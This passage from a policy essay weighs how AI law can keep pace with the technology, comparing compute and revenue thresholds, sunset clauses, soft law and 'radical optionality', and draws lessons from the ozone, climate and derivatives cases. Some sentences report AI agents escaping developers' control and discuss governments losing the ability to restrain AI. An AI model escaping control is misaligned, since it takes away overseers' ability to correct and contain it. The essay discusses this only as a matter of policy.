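SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act combined a compute threshold with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Dickinson and Frazier use these two bills as their main examples of brittle drafting, but the cost test would have partly adjusted the laws' coverage automatically. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so the price of a training run of fixed size falls by about a third annually. A run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100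 million and no longer be covered. Frontier runs grow much faster than chips get cheaper, though, so the test would have slowed the spread of the law without stopping it. SB 1047's yearly updates to its compute threshold would also have provided the kind of flexibility that its critics say legislators neglect.

A test of company size, such as revenue, needs only an ordinary statute, and its thresholds go out of date slowly. It fails when a company's revenue doesn't reflect the danger of its models. A well-funded laboratory may have a very capable model before it has many customers, and Newsom's objection about small, specialised models applies to revenue thresholds as much as to compute thresholds. SB 53 also applies its revenue test only to companies that have already crossed its compute threshold, so the test shares many of that threshold's flaws.

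### Outcome standards and expiry dates

An outcome standard specifies the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was one such standard, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would apply another. These standards can last for decades because what they require changes as good practice changes.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on standards that courts already apply. If an AI system injures someone, judges can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless, as they do for industrial machinery. This requires no new legislation, and each lawsuit brings out facts that legislators could not have predicted.

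But courts normally act after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the harm is a pandemic. Ball, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, mocked the idea that it is enough to hold the terrorist liable: "I look forward to suing them." Thierer's Microsoft example also counts against this proposal, because it shows a case under existing law falling behind the market. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need narrow and temporary statutes, and recommend three devices for them.

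- A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it.
- A sunrise clause delays the law until some condition exists, such as an agency able to enforce it.
- A required review checks later whether the law reduced the harm.

A sunset clause works well in a legislature that can pass laws, but in a deadlocked one it favours whichever side benefits from inaction. A useful rule may expire because 41 senators prefer to let it lapse. A sunrise clause has a different weakness. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes that a safety rule take effect once AI has made compliance cheap. In one example, the commerce secretary would first have to find that an automated system could identify the models a law covers for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1 per cent. LawAI acknowledges that a strongly deregulatory administration could delay that finding for a long time.

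Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will write adaptable laws, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. The worry is reasonable, but they compare actual legislatures with courts at their best, which makes relying on courts look better than it is.

### Soft law

Soft law needs no vote and can change within weeks. Marchant prefers it for AI on practical grounds but acknowledges its shortcomings. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments.

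The programmes that work best have some indirect means of enforcement. Leading scientific journals, for example, publish research on stem cells only if the scientists have followed agreed standards. A researcher who ignores the standards loses the chance to publish in those journals, even though no law applies. AI developers seldom face anything similar, and Marchant concedes that companies are less willing to follow guidelines that reduce their profits.

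Marchant also observes that makers of self-driving cars have a reason to follow voluntary standards because they want to avoid formal regulation. That reason is weaker if companies know Congress cannot pass a law, which is a problem for anyone who proposes soft law as a substitute for legislation when Congress is deadlocked.

Binding law sometimes comes first. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he called for had been law in Europe since August 2025.

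### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of LawAI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, an approach they call radical optionality. A government would build strong institutions, ensure that it receives information from developers, and create legal powers it could use if the danger became clear.

They assume that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what its benefits and dangers will be, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that capable institutions take years to build, because a government has to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing.

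In this proposal, Winter and Bullock take the pacing problem seriously but do not accept that governments should stand aside. They agree that officials predict technology badly, and think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier power stations open. But they argue that a completely hands-off policy makes sense only to someone who tacitly doubts that AI will become very powerful. Few people would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. Bullock (2026) presents the proposal as an alternative both to a hands-off policy and to banning frontier models until their developers prove them safe.

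"Radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because even a small improvement in the outcome could be worth far more. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, far less than they have in mind.

The strategy needs a legislature to provide regular funding and pass a law requiring companies to provide information. Both are easier to pass than a licensing system, and the House Science Committee's unanimous vote on CAISI suggests that Republicans will support some of this. But preparation can be undone. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement in a day, and an agency that loses its experts cannot replace them quickly.

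Experts also disagree about when governments should move from preparation to action. Winter and Bullock would wait until the need for regulation is clear. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Control is much easier before training than afterwards, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but a buyer or thief could run the finished model on a few.

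Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Four are reversible, such as AI companies' growing political influence, and six are difficult to reverse. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, such as better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Someone who doubts that such a model is coming soon can reasonably prefer Winter and Bullock's patience, but their strategy would be more convincing if they specified what evidence should end the wait.

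### Whether the pacing problem excuses delay

The pacing argument provides some support for delay, since both the EU and California used the time to learn. The EU's first draft of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, so if the Parliament had adopted it within a year, the Act would not have covered the systems that now matter most. In 2025, California had an expert report that it did not have when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

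Waiting did not always produce better rules. Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Epoch AI's records contained no model that large. California used the same number in a law that took effect 26 months later, by which time the compute used in frontier training runs had probably grown about 30-fold. The law's revenue test made up for some of this, but the delay had made the compute threshold less suitable, and it was based on no better information.

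Critics who use the pacing problem to dismiss political obstacles also tend to treat the speed of lawmaking as fixed. But in the essay for The Bridge, Thierer lists dysfunctional American government as one of the problem's three causes, because it piles new rules on old ones and loses the ability to adapt. If so, gridlock is part of the pacing problem, and the pacing problem is no reason to dismiss it. The third premise, that mistakes persist, is also truest of a legislature that can hardly pass anything, because repealing a law takes as many votes as passing one.

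The argument that law cannot keep pace with AI is strong against a detailed test that every model must pass, or a licence based on one measurement from 2023. But it has little force against duties to report the theft of a model or to protect employees who reveal a danger, since neither depends on how the model was trained. In August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed AI agents escaping control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for compulsory ones.

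Reporting rules also reduce the ignorance that the second premise depends on. If a legislature postpones them because it knows too little, it will know little more a year later, when frontier training runs will be about five times larger. Delaying these rules therefore makes the pacing problem worse. Delaying detailed technical standards by a year or two may be worthwhile if the government pays people to study the question in the meantime.

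Polarisation and deregulatory sentiment are especially damaging here because most of the good responses to the pacing problem involve trusting officials with discretion. A Democrat may hesitate to let Trump's commerce secretary decide which models a law covers, and a Republican may hesitate to give the next Democratic secretary that power. Officials who dislike regulation can leave an adjustable threshold unchanged for years. Legislators who expect this have a reason to write fixed numbers into the statute, but fixed numbers go out of date fastest.

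## Ozone, climate and financial derivatives

In AI politics, party conflict and reluctance to regulate usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Three older risks help separate them because each involved a different mix of the two. Ozone depletion became an issue under a president who disliked regulation, but the parties were not divided over it. Climate change began with little party division and became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. Private financial derivatives stayed largely unregulated because senior officials in both parties wanted them to.

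### Ozone under a deregulatory president

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets in more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

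The states moved early, as they later did on AI. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that legislators in a dozen states introduced bills on CFCs during 1975, and that Oregon banned them in spray cans. A national ban on most CFC spray cans followed in 1978. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses, but industry blocked them. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, promising less regulation.

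*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that manufacturers began looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of rules that would make anyone buy them. Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss had also fallen. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that deregulatory sentiment does harm before any bill fails, since it leads companies to think they needn't prepare.

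In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals. Negotiators therefore acted on a theory, some laboratory evidence and a frightening observation that nobody could yet explain.

Reagan's cabinet was divided. Officials led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, questioned the science and wanted weaker limits, while the State Department and the EPA wanted to halve CFC use in two stages. A June 1987 memorandum from the White House Domestic Policy Council records the position of each department and agency on the second stage, a further cut of 30 per cent.

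| Position on the further 30 per cent cut | Supporters |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic, unless two-thirds of the treaty's members vote to stop it | State, EPA |
| Only if a majority of members vote for it | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the environmental quality council, the trade representative |
| Not scheduled | Commerce, Interior, the science office |

Reagan initialled the first option, siding with two of the eleven. Under that option, CFC use would fall if the members could not agree, whereas under the second it would stay where it was, so the choice between them decided who would benefit from a deadlock. Most proposals for AI rules resemble the second option, because nothing happens until a majority agrees.

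The most persuasive argument came from Reagan's economists, who had initially been sceptical of regulation. Their analysis, published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives. It also helped that Secretary of State George Shultz intervened personally, that without a treaty the courts would probably have forced the EPA to regulate American companies alone, and that Reagan had twice had skin cancer removed. On 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. He made his decision six days later, and the National Security Archive concedes that nobody knows exactly what settled his mind.

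The Senate approved the treaty in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0, after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

A presumption against regulation can evidently give way to evidence, even when most of the harm lies in the future. But the economists could estimate that harm by multiplying a predicted loss of ozone by a known link between ultraviolet light and cancer. Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI catastrophe, because there is no equivalent of the predicted ozone loss. The claim that advocates of regulation can seldom supply proof in time is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for ozone.

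### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

Many scientists thought the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) was far too weak, since it would only halve CFC use by the end of the century. But its negotiators had included a way to strengthen it in Article 2(9), which lets members adjust its limits.

1. Experts periodically assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology.
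2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

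The third step originally protected large users of the chemicals instead, by requiring the two-thirds to represent at least half of world consumption. The members replaced that condition in 1990.

The adjustment procedure works only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about the adjustment power. Under the original treaty, rich countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The members used adjustments to require a complete phase-out by 1996 instead, and they adopted further adjustments as late as 2018. The United States accepted each one without another Senate vote, so the usual obstacles to changing American law did not apply.

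The European Commission has a comparable power over the AI Act's compute threshold but has not used it. One reason for the difference is that the treaty's members had agreed on the long-term aim of eliminating the chemicals, so they needed new evidence only to decide how fast to do it. Critics of the AI threshold share no such aim, and an efficient procedure for changing the threshold cannot create one.

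### Whether the substitutes came first

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that industry already had replacements for CFCs, so agreement cost little. This explanation has some merit. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, the largest producer, identified one leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

Before selling these chemicals, however, companies still had to test them for toxicity, produce them cheaply and redesign the equipment that would use them. Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unconnected with ozone. The numbers were flat until 1987. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 per cent under a second statistical method. The rise was gradual, which suggests that companies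 had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would have filed those all at once.

Most likely, a modest but binding rule made research worthwhile, the research lowered the cost of compliance, and the lower cost let governments agree on stricter rules. This partly supports people who favour light AI laws as a first step. However, the 1987 treaty created demand for a safer product by limiting the dangerous one. California's SB 53 mainly requires documents, which gives developers less reason to invent better safeguards, though the Illinois audits will at least create a market for auditors.

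DuPont changed its position in 1986 and announced support for international limits on CFCs. In the mid-1970s it had owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But CFCs were no longer very profitable, and the spray-can ban had cost American producers sales that their European rivals kept. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments made people stop buying CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting coalition "the green and the greedy".

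Anthropic may have a similar commercial motive for supporting AI rules, but DuPont's example suggests that such a motive need not make a rule bad. Having so few producers also helped. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how 13 CFC makers from around the world began testing the substitutes' safety together within months of the treaty. The antitrust exemption that Dario Amodei wants would allow similar cooperation on AI.

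AI resembles ozone quite closely in the number of firms involved, since only about five developers would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The other similarities are weaker. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers a more expensive substitute. A frontier developer asked to give up a dangerous model has no replacement that does the same job, except perhaps a safer version whose safety buyers cannot easily check. Scientists can measure ozone with instruments, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Each year of delay in ending CFC production meant more skin cancer, but governments could still stop production and wait for the ozone layer to recover. They can't recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

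In 2000, DeSombre warned against treating the ozone treaty as a general model, because the chemicals were few, specific and man-made, and the scientific doubts were unusually easy to resolve.

### The climate vote that united the Senate

On 25 July 1997 the Senate approved the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Robert Byrd was a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel was a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, such as China, over the same period.

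The resolution had 65 sponsors but no legal force, as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) noted that day. It was still a clear warning, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries from its limits, but Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it.

As with the 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium, the margin hides some disagreement. Several senators who wanted a climate treaty voted for the resolution to strengthen America's bargaining position. Still, the main obstacles to Senate approval of Kyoto in 1997 were the expected cost and the fear of helping foreign competitors, and clearly not party conflict. Many Republicans now raise the same objections to AI rules.

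The ozone treaty's members had faced the same problem with China and India, which at first refused to join. They gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and, in 1990, agreed on a fund to help with the costs. China then joined at once, and India followed in 1992. It is harder to see what payment would persuade a government to slow the development of a technology it considers vital to its military power.

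### How climate became a party issue

In the late 1990s, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup pollsters that global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans thought so. The parties' leaders were still closer together than their voters, since both presidential candidates that year, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

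The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. For several months afterwards Democrats and their allies held 60 Senate seats, exactly enough to overcome a filibuster. But some Democrats from coal and manufacturing states opposed the bill, and almost no Republicans would make up the missing votes. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort in July 2010 without a floor vote.

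This case fits the polarisation claim better than most of the AI cases do. The Republican nominee endorsed the policy in 2008, and within two years Republican senators found it nearly impossible to support. Polarisation made each reluctant Democrat's vote decisive, but it was not sufficient to defeat the bill, because a fully united Democratic Party could have passed it alone.

When Democrats next had the chance, they avoided the filibuster. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for clean energy and electric cars instead of limiting emissions, so it qualified for the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The table compares the Senate vote on the Act with other Senate votes on the atmosphere. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 33* gives the figures for 1990, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 343* gives those for the Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons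 (HFCs). HFCs are substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

| Date | Measure | Total vote | Republicans for and against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1988 | Montreal Protocol | 83–0 | None against |
| 1990 | Al Gore's amendment on ozone-depleting chemicals | 80–16 | 31–12 |
| July 1997 | Byrd–Hagel resolution | 95–0 | None against |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | 51–50 | 0–50 |
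| September 2022 | Kigali Amendment | 69–27 | 21–27 |
| July 2025 | Budget law cutting the 2022 climate credits | 51–50 | 50–3 |

The vice-president broke a tie in both 51–50 votes. Senators had deleted the AI moratorium from the 2025 budget bill a few hours before they passed it. The 2025 law ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects, but it kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries. The climate law therefore stayed intact for less than three years, but part of it survives, so it has still fared better than Biden's executive order on AI.

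Only weeks after the most partisan climate vote in the table, 21 Republicans in the same Senate supported the Kigali Amendment, a treaty that would also slow global warming. American chemical and air-conditioning companies wanted the amendment because they expected to sell the next generation of coolants. Polarisation had reduced Republican support since 1988 but had not eliminated it. This suggests that a narrow AI measure with industry support may pass even after the parties have divided over AI in general.

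### Cues from politicians

Few voters read climate science, so many take a cue from politicians they trust or distrust. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, combined 74 surveys to track Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They found that politicians' statements and votes and the state of the economy had the strongest effects. Extreme weather had no noticeable effect, which suggests that visible harm may not change minds by itself.

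In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) compared news coverage of climate change with trends in opinion and concluded that Republican scepticism owed more to messages from Democratic politicians than to those from Republican ones. Republicans who saw Democrats supporting the cause apparently took that as a reason to doubt it.

Both studies follow trends over time, so they can't completely rule out that politicians were responding to voters. Gore's 1990 amendment also shows that a prominent Democratic champion does not always repel Republicans. Still, the second finding is a warning about AI, because Democrats spent heavily in 2026 on advertisements about their opponents' closeness to AI companies. But Republican voters also hear warnings about AI from Republicans such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley, and they heard fewer Republican warnings about climate after 2009. By contrast,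 Reagan's staff deliberately gave his approval of the ozone limits no publicity, so the public had little occasion to take sides.

Climate is a poor guide to AI in some respects. Almost every business and household causes emissions, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models, so AI rules should be much easier to enforce. Clean energy has also become a cheap substitute for fossil fuels in many places, while AI has no comparable substitute. The two are more alike in that much of the danger lies in the future and experts argue about its size, while the cost of prevention is immediate and falls on an industry that politicians associate with national strength. Delay makes climate change worse because emissions accumulate, but a late start still prevents some of the warming, whereas a late start on AI might prevent nothing if a catastrophe comes first.

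Democrats also can't easily pass frontier AI legislation the way they passed the 2022 climate law, in a budget bill that needed no Republican votes. The Senate's rules allowed that law's tax credits because they are spending, but would probably exclude a duty to audit a model, so frontier AI legislation has to win Republican support.

### The derivatives proposal of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Traders buy standard derivatives on exchanges. Banks also negotiate others privately, or "over the counter", and in the 1990s regulators had incomplete information about who owed what to whom.

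On 7 May 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small federal agency, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*. It was a "concept release", which asks for public comments before an agency has decided whether to propose any rules. The agency's chair, Brooksley Born, said that large changes in the market made a review necessary. The case study *Lessons Learned?* puts the market at $29 trillion in notional value. Notional value is the sum on which banks calculated their payments, and it is far larger than the payments themselves.

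Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt, both Clinton appointees, objected within hours, as did Alan Greenspan, the Republican chairman of the Federal Reserve. Their *Joint Statement* expressed "grave concerns" about the release (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). Jim Leach, the Republican chairman of the House banking committee, complained of a flavour of "costly new regulation", according to InvestmentNews. Born told Leach's committee that its bill would prevent the CFTC from acting even in an emergency (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*).

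A Democratic administration and a Republican Congress were on the same side, so party conflict does not explain this. Fear of foreign competition was part of the reason. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes notes from a meeting that April, in which officials worried that the market "could flee to London". People raise a similar concern about China in arguments about AI.

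The critics also objected that if the CFTC claimed authority over private derivatives, a court might decide that existing contracts were illegal futures, and companies that had lost money on them could refuse to pay. This worry was reasonable, but Congress could have met it by declaring the contracts valid while requiring banks to report them.

In September 1998, the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, showed how little regulators knew about such firms. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from writing new rules for several months, and Born left in 1999. A presidential working group, which included the CFTC under its new chairman, then agreed unanimously on recommendations for how the law should treat these markets, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. The House passed a bill based largely on them by 377 votes to 4,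 and Clinton signed the final version, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, in December 2000. The Act left most private derivatives between large institutions outside the regulation of both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The AI moratorium would likewise have removed state rules without creating federal ones.

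Financial derivatives are the clearest case of deregulatory sentiment in both parties. Some of it was evidently sincere. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he had been wrong to expect banks to protect their own shareholders. The same expectation underlies the argument that AI companies will manage their risks because their value depends on future profits.

### The crisis and the disputed inquiry

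By mid-2008 the notional value of private derivatives had passed $600 trillion. One type, the credit default swap, works like insurance because the seller pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold swaps on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to cover large losses. When house prices fell and its trading partners demanded collateral, AIG could not pay, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

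Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis. In its 2011 report, the commission concluded that private derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and that the law of 2000 was a turning point leading to it. Swaps had made risky mortgage investments easier to sell, let investors place further bets on the same mortgages, and tied large firms together in ways that regulators could not see.

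The commission's six Democratic appointees supported the report, and its four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority had blamed too much on weak American regulation. They pointed out that other countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks, and they put more weight on a worldwide surge in credit. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for encouraging millions of risky mortgages.

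Born was one of the six in the majority, and she could hardly be neutral about her own proposal. The dissenters' international comparison is also a strong argument against treating derivatives as the main cause. It does much less to excuse American officials for not knowing what AIG owed, because a housing bubble abroad does not justify their ignorance about an American company. It is less certain that Born's review would have prevented the problem, because the CFTC had proposed no rules and credit default swaps were still a very small market in 1998. A detailed rule written that year might have missed them, but a general duty to report private contracts probably would have covered them.

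Congress imposed such a duty in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which also moved many standard contracts into clearing houses that collect collateral from both sides. The Senate passed it twelve years after the concept release, with exactly 60 votes, including three from Republicans. Other large economies had by then agreed to similar reforms, though only after a worldwide crisis, and their agreement greatly reduced the fear of losing business to London.

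Derivatives resemble frontier AI in ways that ozone does not. A few very large banks did most of the dealing, their products changed quickly, and officials depended on the banks for information. The harm was nearly invisible until it was severe. But banks could make derivatives safer by reporting contracts and posting collateral, and still keep most of their business. AI developers can likewise keep selling models while they report incidents and allow audits, but these measures would not help with a model that is too dangerous to release.

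The largest difference between a financial crisis and an AI disaster is what a government can do afterwards. In 2008 officials could lend money, guarantee debts and take over AIG, but they still could not prevent a deep recession. A central bank can create dollars within hours, but no agency has an equivalent remedy for an engineered pandemic or a model that has escaped its developer's control.
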